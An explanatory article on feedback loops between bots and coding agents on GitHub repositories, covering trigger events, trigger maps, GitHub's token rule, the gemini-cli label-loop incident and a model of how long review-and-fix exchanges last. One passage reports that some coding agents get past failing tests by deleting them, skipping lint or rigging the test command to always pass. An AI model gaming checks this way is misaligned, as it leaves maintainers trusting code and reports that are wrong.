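# Feedback loops between automated bots on software repositories

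## How a bot's comment becomes a code change

A feedback loop between bots on a software repository is a cycle in which one program comments on a proposed code change, a second program changes the code in reply, and that change triggers the first program again. Sites such as GitHub host repositories, which hold a project's files and their history, along with discussion about the code. Programs have worked on these sites alongside people for well over a decade, at first mainly to run tests. Language models have since begun to both write and review code, so the cycle can run without a person taking part. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an AI agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

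### The parts of a repository

Work often starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request on the repository's tracker. Anyone can file one on a public repository. Whoever works on it makes a branch, which GitHub's glossary defines as a parallel version of the repository, and saves changes there as commits. Each commit has its own ID and records what changed, who changed it and when. A pull request then proposes those commits to the project. It shows the diff (the lines added and removed) and stays open to comments until someone merges it into the main code or closes it.

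Comments on a pull request take three forms, and GitHub sends a different event for each. An ordinary comment appears in the general conversation. A review comment is attached to a particular line of the diff. A review combines line comments with a summary and a verdict, such as approval or a request for changes.

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change and reports a pass or a failure on the pull request. The practice is old and widespread. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had CI services.

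A bot is any account or workflow that acts on the repository automatically. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs when a given event occurs. A program can act through a user account that someone created for it, which GitHub calls a machine user, or as a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity and usually a username ending in `[bot]`. The name on an action doesn't always show whether a bot took it. Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) introduced a setting that makes the user the sole author of commits made by Jules, Google's coding agent. Anyone who checks only the commit's author will think a person did that work.

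### Fixed rules, language models and four jobs

Many bots follow fixed rules. A labeller tags issues by the words in them. A dependency updater such as Dependabot opens a pull request when a library the project uses has a newer version, and a linter checks code against a list of style and correctness rules. Because the list is finite, an author can normally resolve all of a linter's findings. Fixed-rule bots can still loop. If two formatters enforce opposite conventions and both can push commits, each will undo the other's work indefinitely. Kamalı and colleagues write that the older tools could flag a null pointer or run a test but could not suggest a simpler design.

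A bot that uses a language model can suggest a code change. It can also comment on naming, missing tests, or a case that nobody had considered, and a second run over the same code may produce new comments. This breadth makes the bot useful as a reviewer, but its comments don't come from a fixed list, so there is no guarantee that they will run out.

Bots do four jobs. A triager sorts incoming issues, an author writes a change and opens the pull request, a reviewer comments on it, and a fixer changes the code in response to comments or failed tests. A coding agent, a bot that uses a language model to write or change code, commonly serves as both author and fixer, while a review bot serves as reviewer. Product names don't always show which jobs a bot does. The company Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and a review bot, Devin Review, while Bugbot, the review bot of the code-editor company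 Cursor, also writes fixes. A reviewer and a fixer that respond to each other are enough to form a loop, so the jobs matter more than the names when looking for one.

### One round, step by step

A trigger is a repository event, such as a new comment or commit, that starts a bot. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists the events a workflow can respond to. Services outside GitHub receive similar notices over the web. Suppose a person reports that a program's spreadsheet export drops the last row. The table traces that report through to the second review, using GitHub's names for the events.

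| Step | What the actor reads | What it writes | Event this creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person files an issue | The faulty spreadsheet | A description of the fault | `issues`, type `opened` |
| A coding agent opens a pull request | The issue, the code, test results | A branch, commits, a pull request | `push`; `pull_request`, type `opened` |
| A review bot comments | The diff and the code around it | A review with line comments | `pull_request_review`, type `submitted`; `pull_request_review_comment`, type `created` |
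| The coding agent replies with a fix | The comments and the code | A new commit on the same branch | `push`; `pull_request`, type `synchronize` |
| The review bot runs again | The new commit and its own earlier findings | New comments, or none | As in the first review |

The first step, from issue to agent, doesn't always need a person. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, its coding agent can start when someone assigns it an issue or mentions @copilot in a comment, or when an automation starts it each time an issue opens. After an assignment, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the agent marks the issue with an emoji, creates a branch and opens a draft pull request that links back to the issue. It then works in a temporary environment, pushing commits and updating the description as it goes, and requests a review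 at the end. One task can therefore create several events before anyone has commented on the code, and a review bot that runs on every push may comment on unfinished work.

A review bot mostly reads the diff, though a project can give it more to read. Devin Review, for instance, also reads `AGENTS.md` and `REVIEW.md`, where Cognition invites teams to write down their conventions. Review bots post their output as line comments on the pull request. A bot that posts a general summary instead triggers a separate event, `issue_comment`, because GitHub handles conversation on a pull request the same way as conversation on an issue. A maintainer who watches only for review events will miss those summaries.

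When a fixer bot commits a change to a pull request, the commit can trigger another review without special configuration. GitHub gives any update to a pull request's branch the type `synchronize`, and workflows that respond to pull requests run on that type by default, as they do when a pull request is opened or reopened. The scope of the new review varies by product. According to Cognition's *Devin Review*, the manual for that bot, a repeat review usually looks for bugs that the latest changes introduced or affected, and checks whether the new commits fixed the earlier findings. If the commits substantially change what the pull request does, the bot may review all of it again, including code that had already passed.

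A round consists of one pass of comments, the changes made in response, and the new review those changes trigger. If the fixer acts on a comment in the new review, another round begins.

Several default settings require a person to be involved before the loop can continue. GitHub does not automatically run a repository's workflows when Copilot pushes changes, and Copilot responds only to people with write access. These defaults vary by product, and an owner can often turn them off.

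### When fixers began to act on other bots' comments

Automatic replies to comments came before automatic replies to bots. According to Cognition's *Devin September '24 Product Update* (2024), Devin responded to comments on its own pull requests while a session was live. GitHub's later approach, in *Copilot coding agent* (2025), was more cautious. Copilot would act only on an explicit @copilot mention by someone with write access, so that people could leave notes without the agent treating them as commands. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) expanded what a mention could do, and one of its sample requests is to address a review comment. A person still reads the reviewer's comment, decides it is worth acting on, and passes it to Copilot.

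On 10 February 2026, Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* announced that Devin could now fix problems raised by Devin Review or any other bot that comments on a pull request, including linters, security scanners and dependency managers. Cognition said users were wasting time copying and pasting between their coding agents and the review agent. Nine days later, Google gave much the same reason for a similar change to Jules. Until then, a failed CI check had stalled Jules's work unless the user set up a connection by hand or pasted the error log back to the agent. Jules now fixes the failure, commits the change and resubmits it in a loop.

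Copying comments from one program to another by hand was tedious, but it meant that a person saw each comment and could leave out any that were wrong or irrelevant. With automatic fixing, either the fixer or the settings must filter the comments, or a person must judge them when reading the finished pull request, after every comment has already affected the code.

Cognition wrote that the feature "massively increased our internal token spend" but that, in return, its pull requests had far fewer bugs. Tokens are the units of text that language model providers charge for. The company gave no figure for either change. The rise in spending is easy to believe, since every extra round adds the cost of another review and another fix, and Cognition runs Devin Review on all its own pull requests. But spending would also rise if many of the rounds accomplished nothing. Judging whether the rounds are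 useful would require the number of real bugs fixed per round, preferably from someone who does not sell the product.

On 26 February, Kaplan (2026) reported in Cursor's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* that over 35% of the changes Bugbot proposes end up in the pull request. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix*, a person ordinarily previews a change and accepts it with a command, but a team can also let the bot push straight to the branch. The 35% figure combines changes that people accepted with changes that the bot pushed automatically, so it is weak evidence of quality. It does suggest that people reject many of the changes when they have the choice. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes a similar option, under which its coding agent attempts to fix any CI failure it detects.

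Cognition's documentation describes a more cautious default than its announcement. According to *Bot comment settings*, Devin ignores comments from bots by default to prevent infinite loops. Cognition has since taken the opposite approach for its own two products. New accounts start with a rule that triggers a review of Devin's pull requests on every push, and with automatic fixing of the findings turned on.

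That pairing also changes what a maintainer can see. On GitHub, if a live Devin session opened the pull request, the session gets the findings before Devin Review posts them individually. It fixes some, dismisses others as invalid, and leaves the rest for a person. A single review then lists the fixed and remaining findings. Counting comments on the pull request would understate how much the two programs exchanged, because the dismissed findings do not appear there.

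### Loops that end, loops that do not, and loops that drift

Cognition's announcement describes a loop that continues until the code is "fully correct". The programs in the loop can detect only that the tests pass and that the reviewer has no further comments, which can happen whether or not the code is correct.

In the missing spreadsheet row example, the agent's first attempt restores the row but crashes on an empty table. The review bot points this out, the agent adds a check, the next review finds nothing, and the loop ends. The one extra round is useful because it catches a fault that a tired human reviewer might have missed. In such cases, Devin ignores Devin Review's "No Issues Found" messages so that they don't trigger another reply.

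Suppose the second review calls the new check redundant. The agent removes it, and the third review asks for it back. Nothing inside this exchange will stop it. In practice something outside does, usually a budget, a time limit or an annoyed maintainer, so a "loop that does not end" is best understood as one that only outside intervention ends. Some limits don't end the loop. Copilot's sessions stop after 59 minutes at most, but a new request can start a new session, so the limit doesn't restrict the number of turns, only the length of each one.

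Loops of this kind can occur without changing any code. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026), a post-mortem under an autonomous agent's byline, describes how the agent's script posted more than 45 review requests on four pull requests within six hours. The causes included race conditions between scripts and decisions based on outdated information, and one of the fixes caused new incidents. The problem came to light because a person noticed the spam.

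The third case is the hardest to spot because it looks like the first. The review bot asks whether the export handles other file formats, and the agent adds two. The next review requests shared code for all three, then settings for it, then tests for the settings. After six rounds, the comments stop and CI passes. The pull request now contains a new export system, which may or may not restore the missing last row. This is drift, the growth of changes and discussion that do not serve the issue the pull request was opened to solve.

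Drift can also make a loop end sooner. In its guide to reviewing agents' work, GitHub warns that some agents get past failing tests by deleting them, skipping the lint step, or altering the test command so that it always reports success. Each of these changes removes a source of comments that could have kept the loop going. GitHub considers code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong to be more dangerous. In that case, the loop ends because the checks are intact but don't detect the error.

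The length of a loop therefore doesn't show whether it has drifted from the issue, since eight rounds may fix eight real bugs and a loop may drift within two. Event records can show whether an exchange stopped and how many rounds it took, but to detect drift someone has to compare the diff with what the person originally asked for. Neither program is required to do this during a round. The coding agent reads the issue when it starts, but after that each program can work entirely from what the other wrote last, and every further round adds two more automated steps between the code and the person who reported the missing row.

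## Finding which bots trigger one another

A maintainer can find many loops before they run, because a bot's settings determine what starts it and what it writes. A trigger map lists the bots on a repository and has an arrow wherever one bot's output starts another. Any path of arrows that leads back to where it started is a possible loop.

### Drawing a trigger map

A maintainer first lists the bots that act on the repository. Each workflow has a file in the `.github/workflows` folder. The settings show GitHub Apps and webhooks (notices that GitHub sends to outside services when something happens). Machine users appear among the accounts with write access. A coding agent that a contributor runs on a laptop appears in none of these places, because it posts from the contributor's own account. To find these agents, a maintainer has to read recent pull requests and ask contributors.

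The *Automation and triage processes* page for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, is a good model for the list. For each workflow, it gives the file, when the workflow runs and what it does. A trigger map needs one more column for the events that each job's output creates. For instance, the project's CI workflow posts a comment about test coverage once the tests pass, and that comment is an event that could start another workflow or bot.

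It helps to write one row per trigger instead of one per bot. The table maps an invented repository with a labeller, a review bot and a coding agent.

| Job | Starts on | Writes | Event this creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller: sort issues | `issues`, type `opened` | The label `agent` on simple bugs | `issues`, type `labeled` |
| Coding agent: new task | `issues`, type `labeled`, if the label is `agent` | A branch and a pull request | `push`; `pull_request`, type `opened` |
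| Labeller: mark size | `pull_request`, type `opened` or `synchronize` | A size label on the pull request | `pull_request`, type `labeled` |
| Review bot: review | `pull_request`, type `opened` or `synchronize` | Line comments | `pull_request_review`, type `submitted`; `pull_request_review_comment`, type `created` |
| Coding agent: fix | `pull_request_review_comment`, type `created` | A commit, and a reply under the comment | `push`; `pull_request`, type `synchronize`; `pull_request_review_comment`, type `created` |

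The arrows come from comparing the last column with the second. The `agent` label starts a new task, and the resulting pull request starts the size labelling and a review. The review's comments start a fix, which adds a commit, and the commit starts the size labelling and the review again. The fix job also has an arrow to itself, because its reply creates the same kind of event as the comment it answered.

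The cycles are easy to see with five rows. On a longer map, you can narrow the search by crossing out every row that no row starts and every row that starts nothing, then repeating this with the remaining rows until there are no more to remove. Here, issue sorting drops out because only a person starts it, and the new task follows because no remaining row starts it. Size labelling drops out because it starts nothing. This leaves the review and the fix, which start each other, and the fix also starts itself. A table with one row per bot would have shown a false loop between the labeller and the coding agent, because each starts the other at some point.

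A cycle on the map shows only that a loop is possible. Whether the bots keep reviewing and fixing depends on what the reviews contain.

Small settings can add or remove arrows. A workflow that names an event without specifying types may run on more of them than its author intended. Gemini CLI's size labeller keeps the conversation short by editing its existing comment on each push instead of posting a new one. But an edit is still an `issue_comment` event, of type `edited`, and would start any workflow that runs on every change to a comment. A single action can also start several runs. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, opening an issue with two labels starts three runs of a workflow that responds to both new issues and new labels.

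Filters can remove arrows from the graph. A Hacker News commenter described a workflow that ran on every commit to the main branch, regenerated a file, and pushed a new commit if the file had changed (the site frontpage has a copy of the discussion). The file included the time it was generated, so every run changed it and triggered another run. A path filter that ignored commits touching only that file would have removed the arrow from the workflow to itself.

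Scheduled jobs need arrows too, although no event starts them. Every hour, one of Gemini CLI's workflows looks for issues that have no labels or still have the label `status/need-triage`, and sends them to a language model for sorting. Any bot that adds that label, or fails to remove it, gives the hourly job more issues to process. The schedule limits how fast a loop can run. Another of the project's jobs runs every 15 minutes, so a loop through it could repeat at most 96 times a day.

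That 15-minute job also shows how two bots can conflict without looping. The job makes the labels on a pull request match those on the linked issue exactly, removing any others. If the job followed that rule literally, it would remove the label added by the size labeller, which would put it back on the next push. The bots don't loop because removing a label doesn't trigger the size labeller. If someone later changed the size labeller to restore its labels whenever they were removed, that would complete the loop.

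The last step is to compare the map with the events that actually occur. A workflow can print the details of the event that started it from `github.event`, and a day of those records will usually reveal a trigger missing from the map. The map also has to include outside services. GitHub notes that not every webhook event can start a workflow, so a service may react to an event that no workflow file mentions.

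### What GitHub's token rule blocks

GitHub blocks some loops itself. Each workflow run receives a temporary credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for acting on the repository. Events that a workflow causes using this token generally don't start new workflows. GitHub illustrates this with two nearly identical scripts that add the label `triage` to each new issue. Adding the label starts any workflow that runs on new labels if the script uses a personal access token, but not if it uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

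As of August 2026, the documentation lists two exceptions. The first covers the events `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which let a person or program start a workflow deliberately and always create a run. The second, which matters more for review loops, covers pull requests. When a workflow uses the built-in token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub creates the usual runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. A fixer that pushes commits with the built-in token therefore can't start the next review workflow until a person approves it, though that person doesn't have to read the commits first. Other changes the token makes to a pull request, such as adding a label or editing the title, create no runs.

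The exceptions also depend on the version of GitHub. The same page in the documentation for Enterprise Server 3.20, which companies run on their own machines, lists only the two dispatch events. A maintainer should check the page for the version in use, particularly after an upgrade.

The rule applies only to the built-in token. A personal access token lets a program act as the person who created it, so an event created with one looks like that person's work. A GitHub App has its own token. GitHub recommends using either of these when one workflow needs to start another, and both also remove the approval step for pull requests. The standard fix for a second workflow that won't start therefore also turns off the protection against loops, which the person applying it may not be thinking about.

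Separately installed apps can also avoid the rule. The rule stops new workflow runs, but a review bot on a company's own servers starts when it receives a webhook. If the review bot and the coding agent in the example are both outside services, the rule doesn't affect the cycle between them. It helps to write the credential next to each arrow on a trigger map, because the rule removes only arrows that begin with the built-in token and end at a workflow, apart from the exceptions above.

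### The gemini-cli label loop

On 15 January 2026, two automations in the Gemini CLI repository began adding and removing the same label on issue 16728. GitHub hides the middle of long timelines, and on this issue's page it hid "4609 remaining items". Commenters found the same behaviour on four other issues opened that day (16723, 16725, 16732 and 16734). One commenter thought the fault recurred frequently, but another pointed out that the shared date suggested a single widespread incident.

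The person who wrote the scripts explained the cause in the Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One workflow removed the `status/need-triage` label under certain conditions. The other restored a label whenever anyone except a project maintainer removed it, and posted a friendly message explaining why. He submitted both workflows at about 10 or 11 at night and went to bed. By morning, the issues that had changed overnight had dozens, hundreds or thousands of these messages.

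Each rule makes sense alone, because maintainers want the label to disappear when an issue no longer needs sorting and don't want passers-by removing it early. Together the rules form a cycle of two arrows, since removing the label started the workflow that restored it, and the restored label met the conditions for removal again.

The timeline's 4,609 items included label changes as well as comments, so there were probably far fewer rounds of argument than the roughly 4,600 some commenters described. If each round left a removal, a restoration and one comment, there were about 1,500 rounds. One commenter said the whole exchange took less than 24 hours, which would mean more than three items a minute.

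A faulty permission check let the cycle run. The project had authorised the bot to change labels, but the check did not test for that authorisation. According to the author, the second workflow should have exempted other bots and automations as well as maintainers. A commenter who traced the repair to pull request 16762 gave a compatible explanation, that the bot did not pass the organisation-level check the project used at first. This commenter reversed the workflows' roles, with one adding the label and the other objecting, but the author's version is better evidence because he wrote the scripts.

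This is an easy mistake to make. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a workflow that was supposed to let maintainers override one of its rules. Daugherty found in *chore: use repo permissions instead of org membership for maintainer override* that the override had never worked. The workflow checked whether the person was a member of the organisation using the built-in token, which is not itself a member, so GitHub rejected every request and the job crashed. The crash stopped the job, whereas Gemini CLI's check failed in a way that produced another action.

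The repair seems to have taken more than one attempt. The release notes for Gemini CLI 0.26.0 list several changes by the same author, and their titles give an outline:

| Pull request | Title, without its prefix |
|---|---|
| 16657 | "ensure status/need-triage is applied and never cleared automatically" |
| 16707 | "enforce 'help wanted' label permissions and update guidelines" |
| 16746 | "prevent label-enforcer loop by ignoring all bots" |
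| 16751 | "enforce '🔒 maintainer only' and fix bot loop" |
| 16762 | "robust label enforcement with permission checks" |
| 17060 | "use author_association for maintainer check" |

The first title refers to clearing the label automatically, and a workflow that did this was half of the problem. The third describes the bluntest fix, which is to ignore all bots. That breaks the cycle, but it also stops the enforcer from protecting labels against a bot that is misbehaving. Pull request 16762 appears to have replaced that exemption with a check on each account's permissions, and 17060 later changed how the project identifies a maintainer. The titles don't show which change ended the loop, and the author said only that the team fixed it as soon as they noticed it.

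GitHub's token rule probably didn't stop this exchange because the two label workflows used a GitHub App token instead of the built-in one. Their comments came from a GitHub App called gemini-cli, which suggests as much. Another workflow in the repository, Gemini CLI's *Assign Issue on Comment*, creates an App token before it changes anything, at least in its March 2026 version. If the label workflows did the same, the rule never applied to them. Assuming that label events started both workflows, switching either one to the built-in token would have ended the exchange in its first round.

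The App belonged to a Google employee's personal account. A commenter who works at GitHub said this happens often, because an ordinary member of an organisation can't easily create an app on its behalf. A trigger map should therefore also record who owns each bot.

The exchange consisted of the same two messages repeated word for word, and readers who noticed this concluded that a small script had produced them. The author mentions no model in the explanation, and one commenter said the same two rules could have triggered each other in 2015. Many readers thought two language models were arguing, which is understandable because the repository is named after one. People joked about the wait for general intelligence, and one asked who was paying for the model's replies.

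The incident therefore doesn't show whether language models get stuck in arguments, or whether they would detect the loop and stop. A model may have had some part in it, since Gemini sorts the project's new issues and may have applied some of the labels involved, and one commenter suspected that a model had written the scripts. Neither possibility would change the diagnosis. Because the comments had fixed wording, a search for identical comments would have found this loop within minutes. The same search could miss a loop between two models, which can repeat the same disagreement in new words each time.

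### Bots that answer themselves

The obvious protection is for a bot to ignore anything from its own account. In the Hacker News discussion, one experienced developer found it hard to believe that anyone would omit this check, since he had added it as the second or third step of every reply bot he had built. Others had seen the mistake several times. Both were probably right, because the check is easy to write for a single program but gets harder as the program gains account names and components.

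One commenter's first event-driven agent had its own name in its instructions, but GitHub and similar services also refer to accounts by ID numbers and other identifiers. When the agent's messages came back under one of these other identifiers, it treated them as someone else's. Comparing permanent account IDs is safer than comparing names. The gemini-cli loop was a similar case in which two programs shared one name. Ignoring the App's own actions would have stopped the loop, but the person writing the second workflow would have had to think of the first as part of the same bot.

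The reverse problem occurs when a bot shares an account with a person. Mercer's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments* describes a user's report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can watch a pull request and reply to review comments through the user's GitHub account. The monitor picked up one of these replies as new feedback, Claude Code answered it, and the monitor picked up the answer. The user saw this four times in one session, across two pull requests. Checking the author's name can't prevent the loop, because ignoring comments from the account would also mean ignoring the person's own comments.

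Mercer recommends checking for the label that Claude Code puts at the end of its replies. The check has to match the whole label, because searching for just the product's name would also discard a real review that mentions it. Mercer is a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells a tool for connecting agents to other services, and the article rests on a single user's report, but the reasoning is sound. The check's weakness is that it is a written instruction to the model, which reads it only after the comment has started a new turn, so the user pays for that turn even when the instruction works. A filter in the monitor's own code would act earlier and wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction.

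Sometimes nobody has written the check that stops a bot from answering itself, because everyone believes it already exists. Another commenter described how this happens in a bot with many skills, where a central program receives each message and passes it to the right skill. The central program has no such check, so each skill needs its own. Later, someone adds a skill without one, assuming that the central program handles it. The new code passes its tests because they send it one message and examine the reply, but never put the reply back into the conversation to see whether the bot responds again.

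That suggests a better test, which is to feed a bot its own output under every account it uses and confirm that nothing happens. The test needs to cover commits as well as comments. In a proposed change to Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*, a reviewer described how Claude's own push could start it again. The change made the action refuse to start when the account behind an event isn't a person's, unless the owner has listed that bot as an exception. This works for bots with their own accounts, but it would not recognise an agent that posts as its user.

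### The email precedent

Email had these problems decades earlier. One out-of-office reply can trigger another, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Keith Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (2004), usually called RFC 3834, advised that programs mark automatic messages with an `Auto-Submitted` header field and not reply to messages marked this way. Because the mark is in the message itself, the receiving program doesn't need a list of all other programs.

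The discussion of the gemini-cli loop includes a story about a customer who wrote to a company's help desk and copied in their own IT support desk. Each desk acknowledged the message with a new email, which the other desk treated as a new request. The loop lasted about an hour and produced a few hundred tickets. A limit on replies within one conversation would not have stopped it, because every acknowledgement began a new conversation. Such a limit would also fail on GitHub if a bot responded to a problem by opening another issue or pull request.

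Another commenter had brought down his school's mail server as a student. The server did not let an automatic rule answer a message sent by another rule, which is close to what RFC 3834 recommends. He found that he could get around the restriction by putting his friend's name in the To, Cc and Bcc fields at once. The two mailboxes filled up, and the warnings about full mailboxes then triggered more replies. Logins ran on the same server, so nobody could work. Because error messages can trigger replies, they belong on a trigger map, including a bot's comment that it has run out of credit or failed to apply a fix.

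A loop grows faster when one message reaches many recipients. A commenter who had worked for an internet provider in the 1990s remembered a mailing list that contained bad addresses. Each failed delivery produced a notice, the list sent the notice to every member, and the bad addresses failed again. The equivalent on a repository is one commit that starts three review bots, each of which posts a comment that starts a fixer bot.

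The `[bot]` ending on a GitHub App's username partly does the job of the email header that marks automatic messages, but a program posting from a person's account has no such mark unless it writes one into the text, as Claude Code does. The larger difference is that email programs can safely ignore all automatic messages, since an out-of-office reply rarely needs an answer, while a fixer bot has to act on the review bot's comments. A project that wants the fixer to respond to reviews therefore has to choose which bots it may answer, and how many times.

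## Estimating whether an exchange will end

When two bots trigger each other in a cycle, the length of the exchange depends mainly on how many new comments each fix attracts. A maintainer can estimate that number from past pull requests and use it to predict roughly how long an exchange will last.

### The follow-on rate

The follow-on rate, R, is the average number of new comments the fixer acts on as a result of acting on one comment. If the fixer acts on N comments in the first round, it acts on about N × R in the second, N × R² in the third, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total is N/(1−R) comments. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit. This model is an illustration, not a published finding about review bots, although epidemiologists use similar arithmetic to judge whether an outbreak will die out.

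The table shows the number of acted-on comments for an exchange that starts with eight.

| R | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 8 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 10.6 | No limit |

Stopping the R = 0.9 exchange after three rounds would limit the total to about 22 comments. The fixer would have acted on about six more in the fourth round, so the limit saves money but does not show that the code is finished.

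The expected number of comments falls below one in the fifth round at R = 0.5 and in the twenty-first at R = 0.9. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for the company's review bot, a review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. Twenty-one reviews would cost $315 to $525 and take seven hours, not counting the fixes.

R is an average, so even when R is above 1, a single exchange can end early if one review happens to find nothing. R also changes between rounds. It may fall as the fixer removes the obvious faults, or rise if the fixes add a lot of new code.

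The model also assumes that each comment is new, but some repeat earlier ones. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot may repeat a comment after someone has resolved or downvoted it. Copilot also can't see replies to its comments, so explaining why a suggestion is wrong won't prevent the repeat. Similarly, in *AstroReview* (2025), a system in which language models review and revise telescope proposals, the reviser sometimes made only superficial edits and the reviewer sometimes repeated essentially the same comments. An exchange like that can continue for many rounds while almost nothing changes.

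### What raises and lowers the rate

R is the number of new comments each fix attracts multiplied by the share of them the fixer acts on. If each fix attracts two comments and the fixer acts on both, R is 2. If it acts on only 40% of them, R is 0.8 and the exchange should end, even though each fix still attracts two comments. For a given set of reviewers, R is highest when the fixer acts on every comment.

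Larger diffs tend to attract more comments because there is more code to comment on. Adding reviewers also raises R, since each one responds to the same commit. If three review bots each produce 0.4 new acted-on comments per fix, an exchange with any one of them alone would end quickly, but together they give an R of 1.2.

Reviewing the whole change after each commit raises R too, because a language model may comment on old code that it passed over before. In *Review Loop*, a published set of instructions for coding agents, the next review covers the whole updated diff if the agent fixed anything. A comment on old code counts towards R even though the latest fix didn't introduce the problem, because the fix triggered the review.

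The simplest way to lower R is to run the reviewer less often. Anthropic's bot can review a pull request once when it opens, after every push, or only on request. A bot that reviews once has a follow-on rate of zero, however many comments it makes. Copilot doesn't review new pushes unless someone turns that setting on.

A project that wants repeat reviews can restrict what they contain. Anthropic suggests telling its bot to post only important findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds over style. A project can also limit minor comments per review, or require the bot to cite a file and line for any claim about how the code behaves. The citation rule should remove some mistaken comments before a fixer can act on them.

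Smaller changes also help. Imbue (2026), an AI company, recommends adding a review step while the agent is still working, to catch problems in small changes before they compound. Some of the exchange then happens outside the pull request, so a shorter exchange on the pull request doesn't necessarily mean less work overall.

Some updates change the number of comments a bot posts without changing the work those comments request. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot has combined similar comments since May, so when it suggests a better name for a variable that appears ten times, it posts one comment instead of several. A project's measured R might therefore change after this update only because comments are grouped differently.

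### One developer's loop

In *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (August 2026), the developer Josh Sherman describes a loop that kept going on large pull requests. He had let a coding agent he built work on its own code, which produced bigger changes than his setup was meant to handle. The reviewer kept requesting changes, the worker kept making them, and the pull request's description drifted from the code. Sherman calls this a "death spiral". It continued until the loop reached a set number of iterations and the system called him in.

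The reviewer saw only the diff and couldn't open other files, search the code or read commit messages. Sherman had restricted it because a pull request can contain text from untrusted sources, and he didn't want a program that reads such text to have command-line access. The reviewer raised every concern it couldn't rule out from the diff alone. The worker could check those concerns against the full code, but when a comment was wrong, it either tried to fix something anyway or gave up on the task.

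Sherman's solution was to change the worker's instructions. They now say that the reviewer has seen only the diff, and that the worker can dismiss, fix or escalate each comment separately. To dismiss a comment, the worker has to check the code and state what it found. The reviewer can read that explanation and object to it, which Copilot can't do with replies to its comments. Sherman reports that the loop is now more likely to end in approval.

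This is one developer's account of his own system. He doesn't say how many rounds or pull requests there were, so no one can calculate R from it. His explanation is still plausible, since a reviewer with little context will flag many possible problems, and a fixer that follows every comment will change the code in response. The new instructions lower the share of comments that the worker acts on, and its explanations may also reduce the number of comments the reviewer makes next time.

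More approvals don't necessarily mean better code. Many of Sherman's repositories merge a change automatically once the reviewer approves it. If the worker wrongly dismisses a comment and the reviewer accepts the explanation, the mistake can reach the main code before any person reads it.

### How many comments deserve a change

Whether a fixer should act on every comment depends on how many of the comments are correct. Two large studies looked at how developers responded to AI review comments, and their main figures seem very different.

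*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines CodeRabbit, a widely used review bot. It covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers replied to, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 public repositories between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers labeled 297 comments by hand, then had GPT-5.1 label the rest after checking that its labels agreed substantially with their own.

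Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% led to a discussion between people. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, so a current version may do better.

In 58% of rejections, the comment was invalid, usually because the fault it described didn't exist. Some of these comments asked for work already done or outside the purpose of the pull request. In the other 42%, the suggestion was technically sound, but the developers preferred their own style or had deliberately chosen a simpler solution. In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a function, and the developer answered that the prototype didn't need any yet. A fixer that acted on every comment would have added it, giving the next review more code to comment on.

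*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments from three review bots in 341 popular Python repositories. It counts a comment as resolved if someone on the project marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. By that measure, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The period these rates cover is unclear, because the paper gives December 2023 as the latest creation date for the pull requests it analysed, and some of these bots did not exist then.

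Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. CodeRabbit made 332,693 line comments in the repositories that Lin and colleagues studied, and developers replied to only about 9% of them. The measured acceptance rate could be too low, because people may act on good comments without replying and reply only to the ones they dispute, or too high, because they may ignore bad comments. The overall rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers accepted none of the comments they didn't answer, to 94%, if they accepted all of them. The study can't narrow that range, and its label for acceptance also includes promises to deal with a problem later.

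A resolved thread is weak evidence that the developer accepted the suggestion, because people also resolve threads to dismiss them. GitHub lets a project require threads to be resolved before merging, so a developer may have to resolve a comment that they consider wrong. Developers also accept suggestions without resolving the thread. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the suggestion in 114 of them.

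Neither study therefore gives the share of comments that deserve action, but together they show that developers reject many comments for good reasons and that a fixer needs a way to refuse. Refusing raises the number of new comments each fix can attract before R reaches 1, from one if the fixer acts on every comment to about 2.7 if it acts on 36.4% of them, the CodeRabbit acceptance rate.

How a comment is written is little help in deciding whether to act on it. Cynthia and colleagues found that 75.5% of comments with a ready-made code change were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. Their measure of usefulness relied mainly on whether people resolved the comment, and developers may accept ready-made changes because they are easy to apply. Their statistical model, which included length, clarity and several other features, was only slightly better than chance at separating useful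 comments from the rest.

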